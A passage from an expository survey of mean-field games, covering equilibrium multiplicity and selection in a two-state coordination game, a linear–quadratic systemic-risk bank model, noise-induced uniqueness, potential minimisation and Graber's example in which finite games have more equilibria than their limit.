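Meanwhile, players at −1 move to +1 at rate z, which raises the average:

dm/dt = z(1 − m), with m(0) = m₀.

If M is negative, the same equations hold with the two sides exchanged.

The equations for z and m form a forward–backward system. The equation for z runs backward from the deadline because the value of a position depends on what comes later. The equation for m runs forward from today's population. They must be solved together because players' switching depends on where the population will end up, which depends on their switching. Mean-field games in continuous time generally have this structure, although most replace z with a value for each of many states and m with a distribution of players.

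The backward equation has the solution

z(t) = 2M/(1 + M(T − t)).

If players switch at this rate, the share of the population at −1 shrinks by a factor of (1 + MT)² by the deadline. An assumed final average M ≥ 0 therefore leads to the final average

F(M) = 1 − (1 − m₀)/(1 + MT)².

For negative M, it leads to F(M) = −1 + (1 + m₀)/(1 + |M|T)². This is the response map. Setting F(M) = M and multiplying out gives the equation that Cecchin and colleagues use:

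T²M³ + T(2 − T)M|M| + (1 − 2T)M − m₀ = 0.

### One equilibrium or three

Suppose half the players start on each side, so m₀ = 0. If nobody expects a majority to form, nobody moves, so M = 0 is an equilibrium. The slope of the response map at this point is 2T, because players with more time respond more strongly to an expected majority. For T up to 1/2, the slope is at most 1 and there is no other equilibrium. For T above 1/2, there are two more equilibria, one on each side of M = 0.

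At T = 1, the positive equilibrium solves M² + M − 1 = 0, so the three equilibria are 0 and ±0.62. In the equilibrium at 0.62, players at −1 switch at a rate that rises from 0.76 to 1.24, and 81% of the population ends at +1. At T = 2, the equilibria are 0 and ±0.87.

An uneven start favours one side but does not always rule out the others. For T = 1:

| Initial average | Share starting at +1 | Final average in equilibrium |
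|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.62, 0 or 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 55% | −0.53, −0.11 or 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.78 |

The two lower equilibria merge and disappear at an initial average of 5/27, or about 0.185. For any horizon T above 1/2, the corresponding limit is

|m₀| = (2T − 1)²(T + 4)/(27T).

This reaches 1 at T = 2, so with a longer horizon there are three equilibria even if everyone starts on the same side. At T = 3, a population that starts entirely at +1 can stay there, but it can also end up with 92% of players at −1 simply because everyone expects it to.

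### Why a finite game has only one equilibrium

With finitely many players, the result depends on what they can see. Feedback strategies depend on the current states of all players, while open-loop strategies depend only on the initial states and the random shocks. This distinction makes no difference in the limit game because everyone can predict the path of the average. But *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games of Controls with Non-Monotone Data* notes that the two kinds of equilibrium differ when there are N players. If players use feedback strategies, one player's switch changes how the others behave from then on.

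Cecchin and colleagues show that their game has exactly one equilibrium in feedback strategies for every finite N. The case of two players shows why. At the deadline, each receives 1 if they agree and loses 1 if they disagree. Players who already agree have no reason to move, so agreement is worth 1 at any time. Let g(t) be how much better it is to agree than to disagree, with g(T) = 2. Each of two players who disagree switches at rate g, which brings a net gain of g²/2 per unit of time. Each also gains g² from the chance that the other switches. The difference therefore satisfies

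dg/dt = 3g²/2, so g(t) = 2/(1 + 3(T − t)).

The solution is unique because what happens later determines the value of each situation. With T = 1, players who disagree start out switching at a rate of 1/2 and end up agreeing 84% of the time.

With N players, a player's prospects depend on their own state and on how many of the others are at +1, which makes 2N possible situations. The payoff in each situation is known at the deadline. Just before then, a player in any situation has one best switching rate, and these rates determine the value of each situation a moment earlier. Repeating this step back to the start gives a single equilibrium. Players don't have to guess what others are about to do, because two players almost never switch within the same very short interval.

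This procedure does not work for the forward–backward system. The system fixes the average at the start and the advantage at the deadline, so there is not enough information at either end to solve step by step to the other.

Backward induction gives a unique equilibrium here because time is continuous. Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, show that games played in discrete time steps can have several feedback equilibria, but have only one if the steps are short enough. They attribute this uniqueness to inertia.

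For example, suppose two players disagree and have one step of length h left. Each chooses a probability p of switching, which reduces that player's payoff by p²/(2h). Switching adds 2 to the payoff if the other player stays, but subtracts 2 if the other also switches, because they then trade places. If the other switches with probability q, the best response is 2h(1 − 2q), restricted to values between 0 and 1. For h below 1/4, the only equilibrium is the one in which both switch with probability 2h/(1 + 4h). For h above 1/4, there are two more, in which one player stays and the other switches with positive probability.

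The extra equilibria disappear because players observe and react to each other's states, not simply because there are finitely many players. Suppose instead that each player knows only the time and their own state, and that the initial states are independent draws. The other players' final states are then independent of anything a player does, so the player's expected reward is their expected final state times M, as in the limit game. Every mean-field equilibrium is therefore an exact equilibrium for any number of players from two upwards.

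Cecchin and colleagues point out that every mean-field equilibrium is still an approximate equilibrium of a large finite game, even when players can see each other. But players who optimise exactly can reach a different outcome, as in Barlo and Carmona's example.

### The initial majority wins

In the unique feedback equilibrium, a player never switches if at least half of the others are on the same side. Being with the majority is clearly better at the deadline. This advantage can shrink as we move backward in time from the deadline, but only at a rate proportional to its size, so it never reaches zero.

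Players therefore switch only from the minority to the majority. If 51 of 101 players start at +1, none of them leaves and the other 50 all try to join them, so the average cannot cross zero. For the initial average of 0.1 in the table, this rules out the equilibria that end at −0.11 and −0.53.

Cecchin and colleagues prove that from any uneven start, N-player play converges to the mean-field equilibrium that keeps the initial majority. They also give two error rates:

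- A player's expected payoff differs from its value in the limit game by at most a constant divided by N.
- If a player and their counterpart in the limit game face the same random shocks, the probability that their paths ever differ is at most a constant divided by √N.

Paths converge more slowly because the average of N players fluctuates randomly by an amount of order 1/√N, while the players' strategic behaviour adds an error of only order 1/N.

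The constants grow without limit as the start approaches an even split, partly because the initial states are random. If each of 101 players starts at +1 with 55% probability, there is about a 16% chance that most of them start at −1, and then −1 wins. With 1,001 players, this chance is below 0.1%.

When 50 of 100 players start on each side, each player sees 49 others on their own side and 50 on the other. Everyone therefore wants to switch, and the first to do so creates a lasting majority. By symmetry, each side wins half the time. In simulations by Cecchin and colleagues, large populations were equally likely to follow either of the two outer equilibria, so their average did not settle on a single predictable path. They did not prove this result, but *On Some Mean Field Games and Master Equations* (2022) also describes a random choice between the two extreme equilibria as the expected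 outcome in such cases.

### A value for every possible average

The forward–backward system follows one path of the population at a time. As *Deep Backward and Galerkin Methods for the Finite State Master Equation* (2024) explains, the solution of the master equation instead gives a player's value for every time, every state of the player and every distribution of the population. The master equation is the limit-game counterpart of the equations that N players solve by backward induction.

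*Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* (Cecchin and Delarue, 2020) describes solutions of the forward–backward system as the characteristics of the master equation, the curves along which that equation's solution can be traced back from its values at the final time. If every starting point has only one equilibrium, these curves do not cross, and the master equation can have a smooth solution. Where there are several equilibria, curves with different values meet at the same point.

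In the two-state game, let Z(s, m) be the advantage of being at +1 when the average is m and an amount of time s is left. The master equation then reduces to

∂Z/∂s + ∂/∂m(mZ|Z|/2 − Z²/2) = 0, with Z(0, m) = 2m.

Equations of this form also describe shock waves in gases. At the deadline, Z is a straight line in m. With more time left, it gets steeper around m = 0, and at s = 1/2 it becomes vertical there. For larger s, there is no smooth solution, but there are several with jumps. A standard criterion from the theory of shock waves selects one, called the entropy solution.

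This solution jumps at m = 0. With one unit of time left, the advantage of +1 is −0.76 if the average is just below zero and +0.76 if it is just above. When one state has a tiny majority, players in the other state therefore switch to it at a rate of 0.76. At the jump, a few players can decide where the whole population goes. Away from the jump, the N-player values converge to this solution.

The proof by Cecchin and colleagues needs only the fact that the average never crosses the jump, and doesn't use the entropy criterion. The criterion may be unreliable in other games, since *On Some Mean Field Games and Master Equations* describes cases in which parts of the entropy solution correspond to no equilibrium.

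The game also has a potential, equal to the population's total switching costs minus M²/2. The mean-field equilibria are its stationary points, and its value at each of them is

M²(T − 1/2 − T|M|).

For T = 1 and an initial average of 0.1, the potential is −0.085 at the equilibrium whose average ends at 0.68, −0.009 at the one ending at −0.53, and 0.005 at the one ending at −0.11. As N grows, play in the N-player game converges to the equilibrium with the lowest potential. Cecchin and Delarue show that adding common noise and letting it shrink to zero also selects minimisers of the potential, in games with any finite number of states.

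A natural conjecture is that N-player equilibria converge to minimisers whenever the limit game has a potential. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, report that mathematicians had shown this in only two examples, one of them the two-state game. They also prove it for a class of games with quadratic costs and open-loop strategies.

Selecting mean-field equilibria by taking limits of N-player equilibria may also leave more than one. Cecchin and colleagues cite a game by Nutz, San Martin and Tan in which players decide when to stop. Some of its mean-field equilibria are always limits of N-player equilibria, others may be, and the rest never are.

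### When agreement pays all along

*On non-unique solutions in mean field games* (Hajek and Livesay, 2019) studies a game in which players want to be in the majority throughout, not only at the deadline. At each moment, a player incurs a penalty equal to the share of others in the opposite state. There is no final reward, and players may also switch states involuntarily at a rate η.

If players start evenly split between the two states and never flip involuntarily, the game has a single equilibrium for T up to π/2 (about 1.57). Two more equilibria appear each time T passes an odd multiple of π/2, so there are three at T = 2, seven at T = 10 and thirteen at T = 20.

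In the additional equilibria, the majority can change sides repeatedly. Let x be the population average and y the advantage of being at +1. Close to an even split, the forward–backward system is approximately

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x.

In the first equation, players move to the side with the advantage. In the second, this advantage falls as the time during which +1 holds the majority runs out. Together, the equations describe an oscillation with a period of 2π. Players can start leaving a side that still has the majority because they expect others to leave too. An equilibrium must start at x = 0 and end at y = 0, since position no longer matters at the deadline. Apart from the constant even split, each equilibrium therefore covers a quarter of an oscillation, three quarters, five quarters and so on. Larger swings take longer, so each of these patterns is possible if the horizon is long enough.

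Involuntary flips make planning ahead less valuable. If η is at least 1/2, there is only one equilibrium for any horizon. If η is 1/4 and the start is even, the first extra pair of equilibria appears at a horizon of about T = 2.4. *On non-uniqueness in mean field games* (Bayraktar and Zhang, 2019) shows that when η is below 1/2, the number of equilibria also grows without limit as the horizon grows from uneven starts that are not too lopsided. For η = 1/4, an initial average beyond about ±0.58 leaves only one equilibrium, however long the horizon.

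With finitely many players, there is again exactly one feedback equilibrium. Hajek and Livesay conjectured that the limits of N-player play are the stable fixed points of the response map, which turns one whole path of the population into another. A fixed point is stable if repeated best response returns to it after a small disturbance.

Hajek and Livesay had some evidence for this. In simulations with 400 players and an even start, the population went to one side and stayed there. For T = 20, they also disturbed equilibrium paths on which the majority changed sides once, and repeated best response led from there to an equilibrium in which it never changed sides. For the constant even split without involuntary flips, they calculated that each round of best response multiplies a disturbance by up to (2T/π)². This factor exceeds 1 exactly when T is above π/2, the horizon at which the other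 equilibria appear. But some paths on which the majority changed sides seemed stable against very small disturbances, and they could not rule out numerical errors.

Bayraktar and Zhang say their work resolves the conjecture when there are no involuntary flips. They prove that from an uneven start, N-player play converges to the equilibrium in which the initial majority lasts until the deadline. As in the game with a final reward, players in the majority never choose to switch. For η between 0 and 1/2, involuntary flips can carry the population across an even split, so this argument fails, and they leave that case open. From an even start, they expect each of two equilibria to occur half the time. This contradicts the conjecture as worded, because the conjecture defines a limit as a single predictable path.

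The game with a final reward, which Hajek and Livesay's general model allows, raises a further problem for the conjecture. With T = 1 and an initial average of 0.1, the response map has a slope of about 0.61 at the equilibrium that ends at −0.53, so this equilibrium is stable. If everyone expects a final average of −0.50, repeated best response gives −0.51, then −0.52, and converges to −0.53. But N-player play converges to the equilibrium at 0.68, because players in the majority never leave it. So a stable equilibrium need not be a limit of N-player play. In this game, the limit is nevertheless stable for every uneven start, because the slope at the equilibrium that keeps the initial majority is always below 1.

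## Agents with quadratic costs steering relative to the mean

The forward–backward system is usually harder to solve when players steer a number up or down than when they can only switch states, as in the two-state game. It becomes much simpler when each player's state changes linearly with their control and their costs are quadratic. Some of these linear–quadratic games have exact solutions for any number of players.

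Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013), in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, use one to describe N banks that try to keep their reserves close to the average. Let x be the logarithm of a bank's reserves and m the population average of x, which includes the bank's own. The bank's shortfall is y = m − x, which is negative if it has more than the average. It borrows from a central bank at a rate α, or lends if α is negative. Random shocks also move its reserves. In a simplified version of the model, the bank pays

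α²/2 + εy²/2

per unit of time, where ε measures how much it minds being away from the average. At the deadline T it pays a further cy²/2.

### One equation for N banks

Suppose that a bank's expected remaining cost is η(t)y²/2, plus an amount that does not depend on y. If it borrows one more unit, its reserves rise by one unit and the average rises by 1/N, so its shortfall falls by 1 − 1/N. This saves (1 − 1/N)ηy. The marginal cost of borrowing is α, so the best rate is

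α = (1 − 1/N)ηy.

When all banks follow this rule, their borrowing and lending cancel out, because the shortfalls add up to zero. The central bank only passes funds from one bank to another. The average moves with the shocks alone, and each bank's shortfall shrinks at the rate (1 − 1/N)η. The expected remaining cost has to fall over time by exactly what the bank pays. Collecting the terms in y² gives

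dη/dt = (1 − 1/N²)η² − ε, with η(T) = c.

An equation of this type, with the square of the unknown on the right-hand side, is a Riccati equation. It replaces N linked equations that each depend on the reserves of all N banks. The square can make the solution of a Riccati equation grow without limit in finite time, but here η stays positive and finite. In the limit game with c = 0, the solution is

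η = √ε tanh(√ε(T − t)).

For ε = 1, a bank closes its shortfall at a rate near 1 when the deadline is far away. With half a unit of time left, the rate is 0.46. It then falls to zero, because the bank has too little time to benefit from being closer to the average.

### Reacting to the others or sticking to a plan

This calculation assumes feedback strategies, so the other banks react to the current average. In an open-loop equilibrium, they keep to plans that depend on the random shocks but not on what the bank does. The best rate has the same form, but the equation becomes

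dη/dt = (1 − 1/N)η² − ε.

The difference comes from how the other banks respond. When a bank with a shortfall borrows one more unit, it raises the average slightly. Under feedback strategies, the other banks then borrow a little more, which raises the average further and undoes part of the first bank's effort. Borrowing is therefore less useful than in the open-loop game, so banks borrow less.

Long before the deadline, shortfalls shrink at the rate √(ε(N − 1)/(N + 1)) with feedback strategies and √(ε(N − 1)/N) with open-loop strategies. For ε = 1:

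| Number of banks | Feedback | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Limit game | 1 | 1 |

The feedback rate is about 1/N below its limit, and the open-loop rate is about half as far below. In the limit game, a single bank cannot move the average, so the other banks have no change to react to.

René Carmona (2020), in *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory*, points out that the open-loop equilibrium is not a feedback equilibrium, even though each bank's borrowing depends only on its current shortfall and so has the form of a feedback strategy. If the other banks did react to the current average, a bank would gain by borrowing and lending a little less.

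### Shocks that hit every bank

In the model, part of each shock is common noise, which hits all banks at once. The common noise does not change the banks' strategies, because it moves every bank and the average by the same amount, so the shortfalls stay the same. But it has a large effect on how often the whole system fails.

Suppose that x starts at 0, that its shocks have a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time, and that a bank defaults if x reaches −0.7 within that time. A bank on its own has a 48% chance of defaulting. If ten banks have independent shocks and lend to each other so freely that they all stay close to the average, they are in danger only if the average falls to −0.7. This has about a 3% chance of happening, but if it does, almost all of them default together. If common noise accounts for a quarter of the variance of each bank's shocks, the chance rises to 22%.

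Adding banks reduces only the risk from independent shocks. As N grows, the chance of a collective default falls to zero without common noise, but only to 16% with it. The banks' strategies don't affect these figures, because their borrowing and lending cancel out in the average.

René Carmona calls this a very naive model of bank lending, in which borrowers never have to repay their debts. The model is useful because it has an exact solution, which shows that the N-player equilibria converge to the mean-field equilibrium even with common noise.

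### How strongly players may follow the average

The banks aim for the average, but in other games a player may aim for a multiple of it, and a large multiple can cause problems. *Large-Population Cost-Coupled LQG Problems With Nonuniform Agents* (Huang, Caines and Malhamé, 2007) studies players whose states evolve differently and who affect each other only through their costs. It shows that there is a unique equilibrium under a contraction condition, which limits the strength of this coupling.

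Identical players show what the condition requires. Suppose each player steers x at a rate u, wants to be close to the target γm + b, and pays

(x − γm − b)² + ru²

per unit of time, for ever, with future costs discounted at a rate λ. The number γ measures how strongly the target follows the average. The best response is to chase a weighted average of future targets. Each player's expected path is therefore a weighted average of their starting point and these targets.

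Now compare two assumed paths for the average that never differ by more than some distance. The targets they imply never differ by more than |γ| times that distance, and taking weighted averages cannot increase the difference. The response map is therefore a contraction if

|γ| < 1.

The cost of steering and the discount rate drop out. They matter if x also returns towards zero by itself at a rate κ, because staying near a distant target then takes constant effort. The condition relaxes to

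|γ| < 1 + rκ(κ + λ).

For example, the limit on |γ| is 2.1 when r = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1. If players differ in κ, the average of |γ|/(1 + rκ(κ + λ)) across players must be below 1.

If γ = 1, b > 0 and κ = 0, everyone wants to be above average by the same amount. Nobody succeeds, and the average rises forever at rate b/(λr). The banks also have γ = 1, but they have b = 0 and a deadline that leaves them too little time to close a gap completely, so their response map is still a contraction.

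The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For κ = 0 and γ = −2, there is a single equilibrium, in which the average tends to b/3, but repeated best response overshoots this equilibrium, as it does with four Cournot firms. Huang himself calls the earlier fixed-point analysis conservative in *An Algebraic Approach for the NCE Principle with Massive Subpopulations* and replaces it with an algebraic method that is easier to compute.

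*Linear quadratic mean field games* (2019) shows that if the response map is a contraction, the N-player equations are solvable when N is large, and that if they are solvable, the limit game has an equilibrium. However, the limit game can have an equilibrium even when the equations for large finite games are not solvable.

### A target that depends nonlinearly on the mean

In *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018) keep costs quadratic in each player's own state and control but make the target a piecewise linear function of the average. Their model also penalises players for being away from zero before the deadline. Without this penalty, the game can be solved by hand and has the same pattern of equilibria.

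Let the game last one unit of time. All players start at m₀, steer at a rate α and experience independent shocks. They pay α²/2 per unit of time and, at the end, half the squared distance between their final state and a target s. The target depends on the final average M:

s(M) = 4M, but never above 1 or below −1.

A player at x who expects the target s chooses α = (s − x)/2 and so expects to end up halfway between the two. The response map is

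F(M) = (m₀ + s(M))/2.

For m₀ = 0, its slope is 2 in the middle and zero at both ends. It crosses the diagonal at −1/2, 0 and 1/2, where the targets are −1, 0 and 1. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom also label their three equilibria −1, 0 and 1, but each label is the target with its sign reversed.

There are three equilibria whenever m₀ is between −1/2 and 1/2. For m₀ = 0.1, the final average can be −0.45, −0.05 or 0.55.

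### The cheapest equilibrium

One way to select among these equilibria is to pick the one with the lowest cost for a representative player. From m₀ = 0, this is the equilibrium with target 0, where players only have to correct for their own shocks. A target of 1 or −1 adds 1/4 to each player's expected cost, half for steering and half for missing the target.

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom consider this a weak rule, because it depends on terms that have no effect on behaviour. Suppose every player also receives a bonus of 2M². Since no single player can change M in the limit game, all best responses and equilibria stay the same. But the bonus equals 1/2 at the two outer equilibria and zero at the middle one, so the outer ones now have a lower cost.

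They compare this rule with two limiting procedures. One adds common noise to the limit game and shrinks it to zero. The other takes the equilibrium of the N-player game and lets N grow. Both procedures lead to each of the two outer equilibria with probability 1/2, and never to the middle one.

### Why common noise leaves one equilibrium

Suppose that common shocks with standard deviation σ₀ per unit of time also move all players. The final average is now uncertain, so players steer towards the target they expect. Let S(τ, m) be the expected target when the current average is m and an amount of time τ is left. A player at x then steers at the rate (S − x)/(1 + τ), and S satisfies

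∂S/∂τ = [(S − m)/(1 + τ)] ∂S/∂m + (σ₀²/2) ∂²S/∂m², with S(0, m) = s(m).

This is the master equation of the game, reduced to a single function of time and the average. Its last term comes from the common noise and smooths out sharp changes in S, just as the same term in the heat equation smooths out temperature differences along a metal bar.

If σ₀ is zero, nothing prevents S from becoming steeper. Its slope at m = 0 is 4/(1 − 3τ), so it becomes vertical when a third of the time is left. With more time left, there is no smooth solution, as in the two-state game. With any positive σ₀, there is exactly one smooth solution, and so exactly one equilibrium. Delarue and Vasileiadis (2021), in *Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games*, attribute the restored uniqueness to the change in the type of equation when σ₀ is positive.

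Common noise rules out multiple forecasts because players must make consistent forecasts for every average the shocks might produce. Without common noise, a forecast has to be correct along only one path, so three different forecasts from m = 0 can each be self-fulfilling. When there is common noise, the average may soon be slightly higher or lower, and the forecast at m = 0 must agree with the forecasts at those neighbouring points. Working backward from the deadline, where s(M) gives the target, leaves only one forecast at each point.

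When σ₀ is very small and enough time remains, S is close to a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at m = 0. A population average that starts exactly at zero soon moves away. Over a short time t, common shocks move the average by about σ₀√t, while players' steering can move it by an amount proportional to t. The shocks therefore dominate until t is of order σ₀², when the average is typically about σ₀² away from zero. After that, steering carries it further in the same direction.

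Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom prove this by showing that the average soon reaches a distance from zero slightly larger than σ₀², and that the probability of its returning to zero afterwards vanishes as σ₀ shrinks. Since the game is symmetric, each side is selected with probability one half. If the average starts away from zero, the same argument shows that the equilibrium on its starting side is selected, which is 0.55 for m₀ = 0.1.

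### Why many private shocks act like a small common one

In a game with N players, the population average fluctuates randomly even without common noise. If the players' shocks are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√N. Each player's control is linear in their own state, so averaging all N players' equations gives an equation for the average alone. This equation is almost the same as the one for the average in the limit game with common noise of size σ/√N. For σ = 1, the independent shocks of 10,000 players move the average as much as common noise of size 0.01 would.

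Open-loop plans in this game can depend on everyone's shocks, so all players know when the shocks have pushed the average to one side, and they adjust their targets together.

The match with common noise is only approximate, because each player's target depends on the average of the others, which differs slightly from player to player. Much of Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's proof shows that this discrepancy is harmless. They prove that any equilibrium of the N-player game must satisfy a system of equations with one solution, but not that an equilibrium exists. Cecchin and Dianetti prove that exactly one open-loop equilibrium exists for large enough N in a related class of games, where the average includes the player's own state.

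The random choice between the two sides is also an equilibrium of the limit game, provided that everyone knows which side was chosen. It works like a public coin toss at the start, although the limit game itself includes no such toss. The random choice from an even start is a theorem here, whereas in the two-state game the evidence for it came from simulations.

### How far uniqueness through noise extends

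Common noise gives uniqueness in this model because all that matters about the population is its average, a single number, and shocks can move that number to any value it might take. In Delarue and Vasileiadis's version, the state can have several components, and common noise in every component is enough. *Linear-quadratic extended mean field games with common noises* (2023) also proves uniqueness when players respond to both the average state and the average control, and the dependence on these averages can again be nonlinear.

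In a general mean-field game, players may care about the whole distribution of states. An ordinary common shock shifts everyone by the same amount without changing the distribution's shape, so it cannot produce most possible distributions. Guaranteeing a unique equilibrium through noise therefore requires much richer randomness. An earlier result by Delarue used infinite-dimensional noise, but the resulting equilibria no longer had the usual mean-field form, in which a player's action depends only on their own state and the distribution.

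Delarue and Ouknine (2024), in *Intrinsic regularization by noise for 1d mean field games*, preserve that form. Their noise can reshape the distribution, and they add a force that keeps players in the same order along the line. They prove that the equilibrium is unique for a broad class of games that need not satisfy the monotonicity condition. The result requires each player's state to be a single number, players to have no private shocks, and costs to be convex in a player's own state. It is hard to think of a market whose common shocks resemble this noise, so the theorem mainly shows what noise can do in principle.

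*Wellposedness of Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2014) proves that games with common noise have a unique equilibrium under a weak form of monotonicity. Many linear–quadratic games satisfy this condition but violate the Lasry–Lions condition.

Delarue and Vasileiadis note that even when noise makes the equilibrium unique, repeated best response can fail to find it, because each round may change the assumed path too much. Fictitious play takes smaller steps, but they could not prove that the ordinary version converges in this game. They therefore change the common shocks in each round and reweight the possible outcomes to compensate. They prove that this version converges, without assuming a potential or monotonicity.

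### Minimising the potential

The game with the bent target has a potential. For a final average M, it is

P(M) = (M − m₀)²/2 + M²/2 − ∫ s(v) dv, with v running from 0 to M.

The slope of the potential is 2M − m₀ − s(M), which is zero exactly when M = F(M). For m₀ = 0, the potential is −1/8 at the two outer equilibria and 0 at the middle one, which is a local maximum. The two limiting procedures therefore select the minima.

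The table compares the equilibria for m₀ = 0.1. The costs exclude the part due to private shocks, which is the same in all three.

| Final average | Target | Cost to each player | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | −1 | 0.303 | −0.073 |
| −0.05 | −0.2 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.203 | −0.173 |

The middle equilibrium has by far the lowest cost for players but the highest potential. The two measures differ because players take the target as given. When the population moves, the target moves too, which raises the cost for everyone who has not reached it. No single player can prevent this, so it does not affect anyone's choice. The potential excludes this effect and sums only the incentives that players act on as the average moves. Beckmann's potential for road traffic differs from total travel time for the same reason.

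Cecchin and Dianetti prove that N-player play leads to minima of the potential. Their proof covers games in which a player's costs are quadratic in their own state and control. The target can depend on the population average in many ways, as long as it is the slope of a suitable function.

The N-player game itself generally has no potential, so Cecchin and Dianetti study only the average. They find an optimisation problem for a single imaginary controller whose best path is exactly the average path of the N players in equilibrium. The controller minimises the potential plus a correction of order 1/N, subject to noise of size σ/√N. Both the correction and the noise vanish as N grows, so the average can only converge to paths that minimise the potential.

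This usually leaves one path. The average converges to a single path exactly when the lowest attainable value of the potential, as a function of the initial mean, has no kink at the starting point. Kinks are rare enough that this is true for almost every initial mean. In the example above, the lowest value is

m₀²/4 − |m₀|/2 − 1/8,

which has a kink only at m₀ = 0. If the potential is convex, as it is for many road networks, there is only one equilibrium to begin with. Cecchin and Dianetti obtain the same selection when they add common noise to the limit game and let it vanish.

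When several paths tie for the minimum, symmetry can determine their probabilities. If players move in a plane and the potential depends only on the average's distance from the centre, there can be infinitely many equilibria, one for each direction, as well as one in which the average stays at the centre. Cecchin and Dianetti show that if the starting positions favour no direction, the average of the N players moves away from the centre in a uniformly random direction in the limit as N grows.

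Delarue and Vasileiadis point out that games like these always have a potential when the state is one-dimensional. With two or more dimensions, a potential may not exist, because the pull on one component can depend on the others in a way that no single function describes. In February 2026, Cecchin and Dianetti described the question of which equilibria the N-player games select as largely open for mean-field games in general.

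## A game with one equilibrium in the limit and several for N players

The two-state game can have three equilibria in the limit but only one for each finite number of players. The opposite happens on some road networks, where individual drivers have one equilibrium while a few large operators have several. Graber (2025), in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium*, gives a dynamic example that needs very little calculation.

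### An equilibrium described by one number

All players start at 0 on a line and have t units of time to move. A player who moves at speed v incurs a penalty of v²/2 per unit of time, plus a penalty at the end of σ times their final position. Here σ is the average of φ(x) over the rest of the population, where x is a player's final position and φ is an increasing function.

If the others end up far to the right, σ is positive and being on the right carries a penalty. A player who expects σ and moves at a constant velocity v has a total penalty of tv²/2 + σtv. This is lowest at v = −σ, so the player ends at −σt, on the opposite side from the others.

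In the limit game, everyone faces the same σ. The response map is therefore

F(σ) = φ(−σt).

Since φ is increasing, F is decreasing and crosses the diagonal only once, however long the game lasts. If φ is also odd, meaning that φ(−x) = −φ(x), the only equilibrium is σ = 0, where nobody moves.

### Two groups with opposite forecasts

With N players, each has a slightly different set of others, so each can face a different σ. Let N be even. Suppose that half the players expect b and move to −bt, while the other half expect −b and move to bt. Because φ is odd, its values over all N players add up to zero. Leaving out a player at −bt removes φ(−bt) from this sum, so the values for the others add up to φ(bt). That player's forecast is correct if φ(bt)/(N − 1) equals b, or

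φ(tb) = (N − 1)b.

By symmetry, the same equation makes the other half's forecast correct.

Take t = 1 and ten players. If φ is the cube root, the equation is b^(1/3) = 9b, which gives b = 1/27. If φ is the cube, the equation is b³ = 9b, which gives b = 3. In the second case, five players end at −3 and five at 3. A player at −3 sees four others at −3 and five at 3. The nine cubes add up to 27, and dividing by nine gives σ = 3, as the player expected.

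| Number of players | b for the cube root | b for the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 31.6 |

For the cube root, b = (N − 1)^(−3/2). As N grows, both groups converge to 0, where everyone stays in the mean-field equilibrium. For the cube, b = √(N − 1), and the groups diverge to infinity in opposite directions.

The two groups can also stay apart at bounded positions as N grows, if φ becomes infinite at a finite point. For φ(x) = x/(1 − x²), defined between −1 and 1, b is √((N − 2)/(N − 1)), so the groups approach −1 and 1. Putting half the population at each end is not an equilibrium of the limit game, because σ would be zero and everyone would prefer 0.

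Players do better when they split up. A player who expects σ incurs a cost of σ²t/2 for moving and gains σ²t at the end, for a total cost of −σ²t/2. For the cube and ten players, each player's total cost is −4.5, compared with zero if nobody moves.

### What leaving oneself out contributes

These equilibria depend on a difference of one player. The two halves make different forecasts only because each player sees one more person on the opposite side than on their own. For the same reason, the even split between minority-seekers and majority-seekers in the first section was not an equilibrium.

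For any two players i and j, the averages differ only in whose position they leave out, so

(N − 1)(σ_i − σ_j) = φ(−tσ_j) − φ(−tσ_i).

If the slope of φ is never more than L, the right-hand side is at most tL times the distance between σ_i and σ_j. So if N − 1 is larger than tL, all players must have the same forecast, and the only equilibrium is the one in the limit game. This argument does not apply to the cube root, whose slope is infinite at 0, or to the cube, whose slope is unbounded. For φ(x) = tanh(20x) and t = 1, the game with ten players has an extra equilibrium with b = 0.11, but no game with 22 or more players has one.

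This is the condition that Vives and Vravosinos report for strategic substitutes.

If the average includes a player's own position, everyone faces the same σ. Players who take it as given then all move to the same place, and only the equilibrium at 0 is left. For the cube and the cube root, this is still true if players allow for their own effect on σ. At a final position y, the marginal cost of moving further right is then

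y/t + σ + yφ′(y)/N.

In both examples this rises with y, so players who face the same σ choose the same y.

### Factions that survive in the limit

In the examples above, the groups fail to converge only because φ is unbounded. Graber also has an example in which σ is bounded but jumps, equaling 1 if the average final position is negative and 0 otherwise. Let t = 1, with five players starting at 2 and five at −1. If everyone expects σ to be 0, nobody moves, the average stays positive, and the forecast is correct. If everyone expects σ to be 1, all ten move one unit to the left, the average becomes negative, and this forecast is also correct.

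In a third equilibrium, the players at 2 expect σ = 1 and move to 1, while those at −1 expect σ = 0 and stay. All ten positions then add up to zero. For each player at 1, the others' positions add up to −1, so these players face σ = 1, as they expected. For each player at −1, the others' positions add up to 1, so these players face σ = 0, also as they expected.

The split persists as N grows, but its limit is not a mean-field equilibrium, because in the limit game all players must face the same σ. Graber shows that if σ is a bounded and continuous function of the players' final distribution, every limit of N-player equilibria is a mean-field equilibrium.

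Graber proposes discarding equilibria of the finite game that do not converge to a mean-field equilibrium, and interprets this as a ban on factions. The two rules are not quite the same, because for the cube root the players form two factions for every even N, yet their positions still converge.

### Four conditions for a unique mean-field equilibrium

Graber's limit game has one equilibrium for any horizon, but it satisfies neither of the two most common conditions for proving uniqueness. *On Monotonicity Conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) compares those conditions with two new ones. For simplicity, suppose again that moving at speed v costs v²/2 per unit of time and that players interact only through a final cost G(x, m), where x is the player's final position and m is the final distribution of the population.

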